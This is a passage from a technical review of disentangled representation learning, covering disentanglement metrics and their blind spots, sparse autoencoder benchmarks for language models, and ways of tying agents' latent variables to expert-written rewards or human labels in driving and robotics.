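If β is 4, the penalty for this variable is 9.2, compared with zero for a variable that doesn't depend on the image. Keeping $z_1$ therefore improves the objective only if it raises the log-probability of an image by more than 9.2 on average.

Raising β therefore makes the model store less about each image. This approach assumes that encoding the true factors is the most efficient way to get a good reconstruction, as Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) describe in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*. Storing less also makes the reconstruction worse. For example, the rotation of a small ellipse affects few pixels, so a model with a high β may drop the rotation and keep only the position. If β is high enough, every variable follows the bell curve whatever the image, and the decoder produces the same picture each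 time.

### Three measures and their blind spots

To compare many models, researchers need a number for how disentangled each one is. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) introduced the mutual information gap (MIG). The mutual information $I(z_j; v_k)$ is the amount that latent variable $z_j$ reveals about factor $v_k$, here in bits. For each factor, MIG takes the most informative latent variable, $z_{j(k)}$, subtracts the information in the runner-up, and divides by the factor's entropy $H(v_k)$, which is the most that any variable could reveal:

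$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{I(z_{j(k)}; v_k) - \max_{j \neq j(k)} I(z_j; v_k)}{H(v_k)}.$$

Here is an invented example with three latent variables and three of the dSprites factors. Position has 32 equally likely values, so its entropy is 5 bits. Shape has three equally likely values, so its entropy is 1.58 bits.

| | Horizontal position | Vertical position | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
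| $z_1$ | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $z_2$ | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| $z_3$ | 0 | 2.0 | 0.95 |
| Entropy | 5 | 5 | 1.58 |
| Gap between the top two | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Gap divided by entropy | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The MIG is the average of the last row, 0.47. Vertical position contributes little because $z_2$ and $z_3$ both carry it, and subtracting the runner-up is meant to penalize this kind of entanglement. But $z_3$ gets 0.60 for shape even though it carries twice as much information about vertical position as about shape. MIG misses this because it compares latent variables for each factor, not factors within each latent variable. *FAVAE* (2019) points out that on simple data, a large β can push all the factors into one variable and make MIG large. If that variable determined every factor and the others carried no information, MIG would be 1, the maximum.

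Eastwood and Williams proposed the DCI scores in 2018, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. A researcher trains a probe to predict each factor from all the latent variables and records how important each variable was to each prediction. Let $p_{jk}$ be the share of $z_j$'s total importance that goes to factor $k$. The disentanglement of $z_j$ is

$$D_j = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{jk} \log_K p_{jk},$$

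which is 1 if the variable matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is an average in which more important variables count for more. Completeness applies the same formula to each factor, to see whether one variable is enough to predict it, and informativeness measures how well the probes predict.

DCI disentanglement and MIG can score the same representation at opposite extremes. If a single variable encodes every factor equally, MIG is 1 and DCI disentanglement is 0. If two variables encode vertical position equally and nothing else, each has a disentanglement of 1, but the mutual information gap for vertical position is 0.

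The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latent variables with factors one to one, chooses the pairing with the highest total correlation, and averages the absolute correlations:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big|\mathrm{corr}(z_{\pi(k)}, v_k)\big|.$$

The pairing $\pi$ and the absolute value allow for the differences in order and sign that even the strongest identifiability theorems do not rule out. The formula is poorly suited to a factor like shape, whose values have no natural order.

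In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested all three kinds of measure on encoders that they defined with formulas instead of training. They knew exactly how each encoder mixed the factors, so they could attribute any misleading score to the measure.

Correlated factors caused the most serious errors. Suppose that standardized scores for caution and courtesy correlate at 0.8, and a latent variable equals twice the caution score plus the courtesy score. Its correlation with caution is $2.8/\sqrt{8.2} \approx 0.98$, but it would be 0.89 if the scores were independent, so correlation makes the same mixture look purer. In the experiments of Joshi and colleagues, MCC reached 0.97 for encoders that mixed all the factors. DCI disentanglement had the opposite problem, falling close to zero for mixed encoders that had kept all the information.

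MCC also fails when several variables represent one factor. An angle, such as the rotation of a heart, is easiest to write as a sine and a cosine, and neither alone determines it. With two variables per factor, MCC was about 0.85, and with ten it was about 0.65, although the factors were fully recoverable in both cases. DCI disentanglement stayed near 1. When the encoder dropped factors, MCC remained at 1.0 even if only one was left, because MCC scores only matched pairs of factors and variables.

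Small samples also inflate MCC, because with enough latent variables, some will match a factor by chance. Joshi and colleagues got an MCC of 0.83 from noise when there were half as many latent variables as labelled examples, and they recommend reporting a random encoder's score beside the trained encoder's. A language model has thousands of internal values, so a few hundred labelled texts are far too few for a reliable MCC.

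The measures differ less in trained VAEs than in these constructed cases. Locatello and colleagues compared six measures and found that all but one tended to rank models similarly. The agreement was strong on dSprites and two of its variants and mild on the other data sets. The rankings from MIG and DCI disentanglement were especially close.

### Twelve thousand models

That comparison was part of the large study in which Locatello and colleagues tested whether training without labels finds disentangled variables. They trained six methods, each with six settings, on seven data sets, using 50 random seeds for every combination. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights. Four of the data sets were dSprites and versions of it with random colours, noise or pieces of Munch's *The Scream* in the background. The other three showed three-dimensional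 objects.

All six methods were VAEs with an added penalty on the latent variables. The β-VAE and AnnealedVAE limit how much information the variables hold, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise statistical dependence among them, and two versions of DIP-VAE push their overall distribution towards one in which they are independent. All six used the same network architecture, with ten latent variables.

Averaged over measures and data sets, the choice of method explained 37 percent of the variance in the scores. The setting added 22 percent, and the remaining 41 percent came from the random seed. In many cases a run with a bad setting and a lucky seed beat one with a good setting and an unlucky seed. Locatello and colleagues conclude that settings and seeds matter more than the method. This is true of the two combined, but the method explained more than the setting added and nearly as much as the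 seed.

Variation between seeds would matter little if an engineer could train 50 models and identify the best. Locatello and colleagues looked for a way to do this without labels. They compared disentanglement scores with quantities that require no labels, such as the reconstruction error and the evidence lower bound, and found no consistent relationship. They also tested whether good settings could be reused, by taking the setting that scored best on one data set and measure and comparing a model trained with it to a randomly chosen model. With the same data set and measure but a new seed, the chosen setting did at least as well in 80.7 percent of trials. This fell to 59.3 percent on a different data set, and to 54.9 percent when the measure was also different, which is little better than chance.

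They also tested whether a disentangled model would let a classifier learn the factors from fewer labelled examples, which is one of the promised benefits. They found no reliable effect, but they warn that their models were not consistently disentangled.

Recent work confirms that the seed affects results, though more for some methods than for others. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the DCI score of the β-VAE on dSprites ranged from 0.157 to 0.471 depending on the seed. FactorVAE varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.031 on Shapes3D, a set of images of coloured objects in a room.

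Newer methods have also widened the gap in scores between methods. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) proposes a method with an average DCI score of 0.458 on MPI3D, a set of images of a robot arm, compared with 0.240 for FactorVAE. The spread across seeds was about 0.05 for both. On Shapes3D the scores were 0.837 and 0.611, with spreads of about 0.1. The choice of method mattered more than the seed in these comparisons, but the new method's inventors ran them.

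Researchers have only partly changed their practice since 2019. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) follows the 2019 procedure, using ten seeds, six values of β, and labels only for evaluation. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) also trains with ten seeds but reports only the run with the lowest reconstruction error, and lists this best-case choice among its limitations. Low reconstruction error was one of the measures that failed to identify disentangled models in 2019.

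Selecting good models without labels remains an unsolved problem. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) repeats that there seems to be no way to tell good seeds from bad ones without supervision. It chooses its settings by checking whether models trained with different seeds learn similar variables. This rules out settings whose results vary widely with the seed, but all the models could still learn the same mixture of factors.

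### A hundred labels

In a follow-up study, Locatello and colleagues tested how much a few labels would help. They trained over 52,000 models on four data sets, with either 100 or 1,000 labelled images. A hundred images are about 0.01 percent of dSprites, and one person could label them in an afternoon.

In the first experiment, Locatello and colleagues trained 23,040 models without labels, in groups of 36 whose members differed in setting and seed, and used the labels only to pick the best model in each group. MIG and DCI disentanglement, computed from 100 labels, ranked the models in much the same order as most of the measures did with 10,000. Picking a model requires only a correct ranking, which is easier to get from a small sample than a correct score. Either sorting each factor into at most five bins or replacing 10 percent of the values at random did little harm to the ranking. Labelling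 only two of the factors weakened it somewhat more. The researchers therefore recommend labelling many factors coarsely rather than a few precisely.

The second experiment put the labels into training. With each factor $v_k$ rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into that range, the loss gained the term

$$-\sum_k \big[v_k \log \sigma(z_k) + (1 - v_k) \log(1 - \sigma(z_k))\big],$$

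which is smallest when $\sigma(z_k)$ equals $v_k$. This approach beat selection in 70.5 percent of trials with 100 labels. Its lead was smaller with binned labels (64.8 percent) and noisy labels (67.5 percent), and it vanished when 100 images had labels for only two factors. An encoder that learned from the labelled images alone did worse than models that also used the unlabelled ones.

Training on labels also assigns each factor to a particular latent variable, an advantage these percentages don't measure. The loss ties $z_1$ to shape, for example, in every run. When labels are used only for selection, an engineer still has to find out which factor each variable represents. Both approaches use imposed semantics, and the experiments suggest that a few labels can help a lot if they cover the factors that generated the data. The labels here came from the program that drew the images, and their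 errors were random. People who score caution may make systematic errors, such as giving every slow driver a high score.

### Sparse autoencoders on artificial activity

Researchers who train SAEs on a language model have no list of the concepts inside it. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) replaces the language model with a program that generates artificial activations. The program has 16,384 factors, each with a fixed direction in a 768-dimensional space. For each sample, it activates about 34 factors, draws a strength for each, and adds their directions weighted by those strengths. SAEs assume that activations are sums of this kind, so an SAE that fails here is unlikely to work on a real model.

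Three features make the task difficult. The directions far outnumber the dimensions, so they overlap. The cosine similarity between a direction and its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15, where 0 would mean a right angle. Some factors tend to occur together. Finally, 10,880 of the factors form trees, in which a factor can be active only if its parent is, and siblings are never active at once. For example, a factor for golden retrievers could be active only if the factor for dogs was, and the factors for dogs and birds could not be active together.

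Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE, each with 4,096 latent variables. They computed MCC from the similarity between the learned and true directions, and an F1 score (from 0 to 1) that measures how well each latent variable detects its best-matching factor. The best SAEs reached an F1 of about 0.88. Simple probes trained with labels for the 4,096 most frequent factors reached 0.974, so the data contained enough information to detect those factors more accurately than the SAEs did.

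Matryoshka SAEs, which have to reconstruct the activity from their first few latent variables alone as well as from the full set, had the highest MCC and F1 but reconstructed poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs, which pick latent variables one at a time to explain what the earlier ones left over, reconstructed best but recovered the factors badly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the directions overlap more, matching pursuit reconstructed even better while its MCC and F1 fell. Good reconstruction is as poor a guide to the right variables here as it was for VAEs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found the same mismatch between reconstruction and recovery on this benchmark, although with its settings the Matryoshka SAEs recovered the factors worst.

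Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the failure to the SAEs and their training, since the data satisfy the assumption about directions by construction. However, part of the failure comes from the setup, because an SAE with one latent variable for every four factors can lower its reconstruction error by mixing factors. They chose this ratio because they expect a real language model to have more concepts than any SAE has latent variables, and they regard recovering factors cleanly under those conditions as the problem to solve.

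### Do the usual scores track quality?

Nobody can compute MCC against the true directions of a real language model, so researchers rank SAEs by indirect scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six scores from SAEBench, the standard collection, and used the artificial activity to check three of them against the truth:

- **Sparse probing** trains a probe on only the $k$ latent variables that are most informative about a concept. High accuracy suggests that a few variables contain it.
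- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** trains a probe for each of several related classes, such as professions. It switches off the $N$ latent variables that matter most to one probe and measures how much more that probe suffers than the others.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a biased probe, for example one trained on data in which all the doctors are men. It switches off the $N$ latent variables most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

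Chanin trained 35 SAEs, five types at seven levels of sparsity, and built artificial versions of each task. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and true quality for the 4,096 most frequent factors. A score that tracks quality should have a correlation close to 1 in at least one column.

| Score | Variables used ($k$ or $N$) | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
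| Sparse probing, single factors | 1 / 4 / 16 | 0.70 / 0.76 / 0.49 | 0.31 / 0.46 / −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combined factors | 1 / 4 / 16 | 0.48 / 0.68 / 0.87 | 0.47 / 0.37 / 0.51 |
| TPP | 10 / 100 / 500 | −0.03 / 0.46 / 0.60 | −0.69 / −0.57 / −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 / 100 / 500 | 0.65 / −0.15 / −0.64 | 0.41 / −0.34 / −0.42 |

Sparse probing passed, but while its score can identify a bad SAE, it can hardly distinguish between two decent ones. For single factors and $k = 16$, almost every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

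TPP failed because it had no relationship with MCC at the usual setting of $N = 10$ and correlated better (0.42) when the task used rare factors that the SAEs were not expected to represent. SCR looks acceptable at $N = 10$, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE that Chanin tested, which was built from the true directions and strengths. SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across variants of the artificial data.

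Tests on a real language model, Gemma 2, supported the same conclusion. With 500 latent variables switched off, TPP and SCR fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. The most reliable score was a version of sparse probing with 113 data sets instead of 5, though it also did poorly at separating similar SAEs.

Even the better scores measure only part of what an engineer would want to know. Chanin shuffled the directions of a trained SAE, so that each latent variable was active on the right texts but had the wrong direction in the model's activity. The scores from both versions of sparse probing stayed the same within noise, as did a score for how well a language model can describe the variables. An engineer could therefore name such a variable accurately and still change the wrong thing by increasing it.

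The two SAE studies partly depend on each other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend their artificial data by showing that it reproduces patterns known from SAEBench, and Chanin then uses it to judge SAEBench. The argument isn't fully circular, because several of those patterns come from probing, which passed Chanin's test. But the number of factors and the strength of their correlations are guesses, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that real networks may contain phenomena nobody has thought to include in the data.

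### When there is no agreed list

All these experiments rely on a list of factors that somebody wrote into a program. The artificial directions have no meanings, so Chanin could not use them to check the score for descriptions. Outside such experiments, people may disagree about which factors belong on the list. Locatello and colleagues note that the underlying factors can be hard to identify, especially in data that people find harder to interpret than images.

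Joshi and colleagues illustrate the problem with an electrical circuit in which an observer can measure temperature $T$, resistance $R$, current $I$ and voltage $V$. Because $R$ depends on $T$, and $V = IR$, only two of the four can vary freely. A model with variables for only $T$ and $I$ therefore loses no information, and a model with all four is also correct. None of the measures they tested could detect that a dropped factor was redundant when it depended on two others, as voltage does. They argue that the right level of description depends on the task, and that nobody can determine it from the model alone.

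Any two of a driver's speed, distance to the car ahead and time gap determine the third. An engineer who lists all three as true factors will give a lower score to a model that represents only two. Caution is even harder to score, because no formula or program defines it. One driving instructor may call a driver cautious for braking early, while another may disagree because the same driver follows too closely.

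## Agents whose latent variables are tied to expert-written rewards

Engineers who train an agent by reward can write their own definition of caution into the reward, even if driving instructors disagree about what caution means. They draw a value of $z$ for each drive and reward the agent for driving as cautiously as $z$ specifies. A comparison with agents that receive $z$ without such a definition shows what the definition adds.

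### Rewards that only make values distinguishable

A policy that takes $z$ as an input may simply ignore it. Methods that train without labels prevent this by adding an observer, a classifier $q(z \mid s)$ that tries to guess $z$ from the states the agent visits. In DIAYN, which Eysenbach and colleagues presented in 2019, the agent learns a set of behaviours (called skills) from this reward:

$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z).$$

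Here $p(z)$ is the probability with which the training program draws the value $z$. With three equally likely values, the agent's reward is $\log\tfrac13 - \log\tfrac13 = 0$ if the observer assigns them equal probability, and $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ if it assigns probability 1 to the correct value.

*InfoGAIL* adds the same quantity to imitation learning. It writes $c$ for the latent variable and $\tau$ for the agent's trajectory, and its extra term is

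$$\mathbb{E}[\log Q(c \mid \tau)] + H(c) = \mathbb{E}[\log Q(c \mid \tau) - \log p(c)] \le I(c; \tau).$$

The two forms are equal because the entropy $H(c)$ is the average of $-\log p(c)$, and both are lower bounds on the mutual information $I(c;\tau)$ between $c$ and the trajectory. Processing whole trajectories of camera images takes a lot of computation, so in practice the observer receives one state and one action at a time.

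The mutual-information reward does not give $z$ a meaning. Suppose $z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an agent keeps short gaps at 0 and long gaps at 1. The observer always guesses $z$ correctly, and the agent receives a reward of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. An agent with the two values reversed receives the same reward, as does one that always tailgates but drives on the left side of its lane at 0 and on the right side at 1. More generally, any invertible relabelling of $z$ that preserves $p(z)$ leaves the mutual information unchanged, which is the same ambiguity as in factor analysis.

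Imitation narrows the choice somewhat, because the agent's behaviour also has to resemble the recordings. In one experiment, the demonstrations contained three unlabelled kinds of circular path. *InfoGAIL* learned one kind for each value of $c$, while the same imitation method without the extra term learned roughly the average of the three. The researchers ordered the colours in the published plot to match those of the demonstrations, and they state in the caption that the colours are not identifiable. Real drivers also differ in more than one way, so a code with two values could split them by following distance or by lane position.

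The driving agent in *InfoGAIL* received one expert-written reward, a penalty for hitting other cars or leaving the road. The penalty considerably increased the distance the agent drove. But it was the same for every value of the latent code $c$, and a reward can give a latent variable a meaning only if it depends on that variable.

Distinguishable behaviour can also be very limited. *COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) compared several skill-discovery methods on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, scoring each by the number of safe ground squares the robot visited minus the number of unsafe ones. On a task with hazardous areas, DIAYN scored about 4 because the robot stayed close to its starting point, where a few different poses are enough for the observer to tell its skills apart. METRA, which rewards the robot for travelling far in a learned map of its states, scored 1,179. METRA solves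 the coverage problem, but its $z$ is a direction on that map, and nobody has decided what the direction stands for.

### One reward for each dimension

To impose a meaning, the expert chooses a quantity that a program can measure and sets a target for every value of $z$. For caution, let the quantity be $h$, the time gap to the car ahead in seconds, and let the target be $1 + 2z$ for $z$ between 0 and 1. At the start of each episode the training program draws $z$ and passes it to the policy. The agent drives, the program measures $h$, and the agent receives

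$$r = -|h - (1 + 2z)|.$$

If $z = 0.25$, the target gap is 1.5 seconds, or 30 metres at 20 metres per second. An agent that keeps this gap gets the highest possible reward, 0, and an agent that keeps a gap of 2.5 seconds gets −1.

This reward distinguishes the agents that the observer could not tell apart. The agent with the reversed scale keeps a gap of $1 + 2(1-z)$ seconds, so it loses $|4z - 2|$, which averages 1 over all values of $z$. The agent that always keeps a one-second gap and uses its lane position as a signal loses $2z$, which also averages 1. Only an agent that keeps the intended gap at every value of $z$ loses nothing.

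With several latent variables, the expert writes a measurable quantity $m_i$ and a target function $g_i$ for each:

$$r = -\sum_i w_i \,\big|m_i(\tau) - g_i(z_i)\big|.$$

The targets have to be compatible. No agent can drive at 30 metres per second with a gap of 3 seconds and stay within 60 metres of the car ahead, because that speed and gap imply a distance of 90 metres. If the training program draws such a combination, the agent has to miss at least one target, and the weights $w_i$ determine which.

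The agent usually has a journey to complete as well. Suppose each additional second of gap costs it 0.3 in reward for progress, because other cars move into the space. Its total reward is then

$$-0.3\,h - w\,|h - (1 + 2z)|.$$

Below the target, each extra second of gap lowers the progress reward by 0.3 and adds $w$ for getting closer to the target. If $w$ is less than 0.3, the agent does best by keeping the shortest gap it can, whatever the value of $z$, so $z$ does not control the gap. If $w$ is greater than 0.3, the agent does best by matching the target exactly. It then earns 0.6 less progress reward at $z = 1$ than at $z = 0$, so control can reduce task reward even when it works perfectly.

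An agent can drive badly and still get a perfect score. At $z = 1$, for example, it could race through a town at 45 metres per second and run a red light, as long as it stayed 135 metres behind the next car. On an empty road $h$ has no value, so the reward doesn't constrain the effect of $z$ there. A dashboard label of "time gap: 3 seconds" would describe what the agent learned to do more accurately than "caution", which implies more than the reward enforces.

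The engineers can add reward terms for speed, red lights and lane position. Each term removes a loophole, but $z$ then controls several targets at once, and someone has to decide, for example, how fast a driver with a caution of 0.7 may go.

### Enforcing a label

Zhan and colleagues use labelling functions to apply the same idea to agents that imitate recordings. Their consistency loss penalises behaviour that doesn't match the requested label. Because a labelling function is an ordinary program, they cannot calculate during training how a small change in an action would change the label. They therefore train one network to approximate the labelling function and another to predict how each action changes the state. They can then trace a wrong label at the end of a path back to every step that led to it. They use the original program for the final evaluation.

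They tested the method on recordings of professional basketball players and on Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The labelling functions for basketball measured a player's average speed, displacement, direction and curvature of movement, and final distance from a fixed point such as the basket. The table shows the percentage of generated paths with the requested label. "Best alternative" is the highest score among three methods that lacked the consistency loss.

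| Styles controlled | Best alternative | With consistency loss |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball: speed, 3 classes | 86 | 95 |
| Basketball: curvature, 3 classes | 72 | 81 |
| Basketball: displacement, 6 classes | 70 | 92 |
| Basketball: all five styles, 1,024 combinations | 21 | 55 |
| Runner: speed, 2 classes | 60 | 79 |
| Runner: three styles, 8 combinations | 28 | 40 |

All three alternatives also received the labels, so the experiment doesn't compare imposed meanings with discovered ones. One alternative maximised the mutual information between label and path, as a supervised version of the approach in InfoGAIL. The experiment shows that giving a policy the label is not enough to make the policy follow it, and that checking the result during training helps a lot.

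The 55 percent figure for all five styles looks low because a path counts as correct only if every label is right. If the errors were independent, 55 percent would correspond to about 89 percent accuracy per label, and the alternative's 21 percent to about 73 percent.

Zhan and colleagues also measured how much controlling the policy through labels reduced its ability to reproduce the recordings, using the log-density it assigns to each recorded action. For basketball, this fell only slightly, from 7.91 without labels to 7.83 with them. For the runner, it fell from 0.60 to 0.28, or about 27 percent less density per recorded action on average. Longer training reversed some of the decline but sometimes reduced consistency.

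Zhan and colleagues also added random noise to the labelling functions, to imitate experts who make mistakes. Consistency with the true labels fell by a smaller percentage than the percentage of labels the noise had made wrong. The method therefore seems to tolerate careless errors, but if a function measures the wrong thing, the agent would consistently do the wrong thing and still get a high score. They leave styles such as aggressive and passive play to future work, because a single labelling function does not easily capture them. They suggest building such styles from simpler functions like top speed, distance to the nearest opponent and number of fouls.

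### A formula in place of the decoder

Neumeier, Tollkühn and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Autoencoder-Based Vehicle Trajectory Prediction with an Interpretable Latent Space*, used an expert's formula as the decoder, like the earlier one for following distance, to predict the paths of cars on German highways. Their encoder is a neural network that receives three seconds of motion from a car and up to eight neighbours. It outputs three latent variables, and two equations turn these into the car's path over the next five seconds:

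$$\hat x(t) = v_0 t + \tfrac12 z_1 t^2, \qquad \hat y(t) = \lambda\big[\sigma(\mu(t - 2.5)) - \sigma(-2.5\mu)\big].$$

Here $v_0$ is the current speed and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$ is an S-shaped curve. The first latent variable, $z_1$, is the forward acceleration. The second, $\lambda = z_2$, sets the size and direction of the sideways movement, and the third, through $\mu = e^{z_3}$, sets how abrupt it is. Training compares the predicted path with the real one and uses no labels for acceleration or lane changes.

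The acceleration has a clear meaning because no other variable affects the forward motion. The meaning of $\lambda$ is less clear. Neumeier and colleagues describe its size as how far the car moves sideways, but the equation gives a total sideways movement of $\lambda \tanh(1.25\mu)$ after five seconds, which also depends on $\mu$. With $\lambda = 3.5$ and $\mu = 2$, the car moves 3.45 metres, about one lane. With the same $\lambda$ and $\mu = 0.25$, it moves only 1.06 metres. Doubling $\lambda$ to 7 and halving $\mu$ to 0.125 gives 1.08 metres and almost the same path, so for slow drifts the recordings determine little more than the product of the two. An expert's formula can therefore reintroduce a mild form of the ambiguity it is meant to remove. The researchers' rule for recognising lane changes sensibly uses both $\lambda$ and $\mu$, and it classified 76 percent of cases correctly as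 a change to the left, a change to the right or no change.

The formula reduced accuracy only slightly on this task. The sideways error was about 2.85 metres or less in 95 percent of predictions. An ordinary VAE with the same encoder was slightly more accurate, but it had 214,613 parameters, compared with 30,020 for the model with the formula. Neumeier and colleagues did not evaluate the forward motion, which they consider easier to predict.

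An engineer can check a prediction by looking at three numbers. For example, a $\lambda$ above 8 is unrealistic in normal highway driving and indicates a mistake. However, the curve only moves in one direction, so it cannot describe a driver who starts to change lanes and then goes back. The researchers say that other traffic situations would need a more general decoder.

### Style as a set of prices

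In the examples so far, the expert specifies behaviour. An expert can instead specify how much certain outcomes affect the agent's reward, and the agent then learns the behaviour. The agents in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* learn this way, drawing new reward weights for every episode. So does the driving model in *Crisp-Drive* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which has a single style variable and was trained on simulated camera images.

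The style variable sets four reward weights: for collisions, for leaving the centre of the lane, for passing checkpoints and for reaching the destination. The target speed and the penalty for taking time are the same for all styles. The policy receives an encoded version of the weights, and it practises first in a learned simulation of traffic and then in the CARLA driving simulator. Han and colleagues tested three settings on the same routes, scoring several driving abilities from 0 to 100:

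| Ability | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 38 | 45 | 51 |
| Overtaking | 45 | 65 | 75 |
| Emergency braking | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| Giving way | 65 | 65 | 45 |
| Traffic signs | 72 | 70 | 65 |
| Mean | 60 | 65 | 61 |

The aggressive setting fits its name, since it overtakes better and gives way less well. The conservative setting is harder to interpret. On these routes, it is no better than the moderate setting at emergency braking or giving way, and differs from it mainly by being worse at merging and overtaking. This lowers the mean ability score by five points.

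The researchers also tested the policy on a small, slow automated vehicle in 180 trials with obstacles, pedestrians and turns. Five of the seven collisions happened under the aggressive setting, and one under each of the other two. The average minimum clearance was 1.41 metres under the conservative setting and 0.94 metres under the aggressive one. Here the order of the styles matches their names, although seven collisions are too few to compare collision rates.

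These results had to come from tests, because a reward weight doesn't prescribe any particular behaviour. An engineer can read from the time-gap reward that $z = 0.25$ means 1.5 seconds, but a collision weight sets only the size of a penalty, so the engineer has to watch the agent to find out how it responds. How the penalty is calculated also matters. In this model it is proportional to the car's own speed at impact, so a car that stops in a dangerous place and gets hit receives no penalty. Han and colleagues describe the style variable as continuous, but they report results for only three values, so it is unclear whether behaviour changes smoothly between them.

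### When people supply the measurement

No short program can detect from a camera image whether a robot is "kicking a ball". In such cases, people can label examples, a network can learn to predict the labels, and the agent can use the network's output as its reward.

*Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* needs only comparisons. The labels state which of two images shows a higher value of some factor, such as the position of an object or the opening of a door. From 256 or 512 labelled images, a network learns an encoder $e$ with one latent variable for each factor. A user lists the factors that matter, and the agent then practises by drawing a goal $z_g$ for those factors and earning

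$$r = -\lVert e(s) - z_g \rVert^2,$$

where $e(s)$ includes only the listed factors. The main comparison was with SkewFit, which practises in the same way but takes its goals and distances from a VAE trained without labels. On simulated robot-arm tasks with distracting objects and changing light, the agent with labelled factors learned faster, and its lead grew with the complexity of the scene.

SkewFit improved only slightly when it used the labelled encoder for its reward but still drew its goals from the VAE, so most of the main method's lead came from practising sensible goals rather than from measuring success better. Another version of SkewFit, which also had to predict the exact factor values, did worse than the main method despite having more detailed labels.

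The agent doesn't practise whatever the user leaves off the list. In the pushing tasks, the test measured only how close a blue block came to its goal, so an agent could have scattered the red and green blocks without lowering its score. The paper warns that irrelevant factors on the list could "blind" an agent to parts of the world. It also warns that an encoder trained only at the start may fail in situations the agent meets later, in which case the reward would no longer measure what the user named.

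Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, collect labels while the agent learns. Their method, SRSD, reserves part of $z$ for a named class of behaviour, such as running or jumping, and leaves the rest free. A person watches short clips and assigns each to a class or marks it as irrelevant. A classifier learns from these labels, and the agent receives

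$$r_{\text{rel}} = \log p(c \mid s, a),$$

the log-probability that the classifier gives to the requested class $c$. If the classifier is 90 percent sure, the reward is about −0.1, and at 20 percent it is −1.6.

This closely resembles the observer's reward $\log q(z \mid s)$. DIAYN's observer learns from the agent's own codes, so the two can converge on any arbitrary signal. Because SRSD's classifier learns from people's labels instead, its agent has to do something that people would call running. The agent also gets a mutual-information reward and an exploration reward for the whole of $z$, which encourage it to find different ways of running. SRSD thus combines imposed meaning and discovered structure in a single latent variable.

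In a simulated room divided into 2 to 16 target sectors, SRSD covered the sectors more evenly than an earlier method by the same group that asks people which of two clips they prefer. The difference was clear with four or more sectors. On four simulated walking and running robots, SRSD generally beat the other methods after further training on each task. Without that training, its advantage over the preference method was not statistically clear.

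The design favours SRSD over the methods without feedback because the labelled classes were the same tasks used in the final test, and at test time the researchers drew only from the skills labelled as relevant. The result shows that naming the right behaviours in advance helps an agent learn them, but it is weaker evidence about tasks that nobody named. Hussonnois and colleagues acknowledge that the agent learns only skills that are meaningful to people, though they consider this desirable.

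Nearly all of the labels came from a program that imitated a human annotator. For the room experiment, the researchers also labelled 400 clips themselves in about 20 minutes, and training on these labels produced similar skills. Their labels differed from the program's 30 percent of the time, partly because they and the program judged paths that ended just outside a target sector differently.

Human labelling also has a difficulty that labelling functions don't, because people can label a behaviour only after the agent has produced it. When Hussonnois and colleagues chose clips at random, only 15 percent of the labels for one robot and 2 percent for another were for a relevant class. They had to use the classifier's early predictions to pick more promising clips, which raised the share above half.

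### Feedback that names nothing

Human feedback can steer an agent without giving any latent variable a meaning. In COLLIE, a labeller marks short clips as good, neutral or bad. The method builds on METRA, so it has a learned map $\phi$ on which consecutive states lie close together, and $z$ is a direction on the map. For each state $s$ it finds the distances $d_0$, $d_1$ and $d_2$ to the nearest bad, neutral and good examples and computes a weight:

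$$w(s) = \frac{e^{-d_1} + 2e^{-d_2}}{e^{-d_0} + e^{-d_1} + e^{-d_2}}, \qquad r = w(s)\,\big(\phi(s') - \phi(s)\big)^{\top} z.$$

A state at distance 1 from a good example, 2 from a neutral one and 3 from a bad one has a weight of 1.58. If the distances to good and bad are swapped, the weight is 0.42. The robot therefore gets more reward for travelling through good regions, whichever direction $z$ it has received. But the labels don't determine which direction each $z$ stands for, so $z = (1, 0)$ could mean north in one training run and west in another.

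The next table shows safe squares minus unsafe squares for three Ant tasks, followed by the average task reward of all learned skills on the task of staying within a range. The last row is COLLIE with a hand-written $w(s)$ instead of labels.

| Method | Go north | Avoid holes | Stay in range | Average reward, stay in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | −4 | 4 | 4 | 210 |
| METRA | −1,426 | 1,179 | −1,247 | −1,149 |
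| COLLIE | 1,333 | 1,149 | 362 | −913 |
| Hand-written weight | 1,381 | 1,296 | 621 | −596 |

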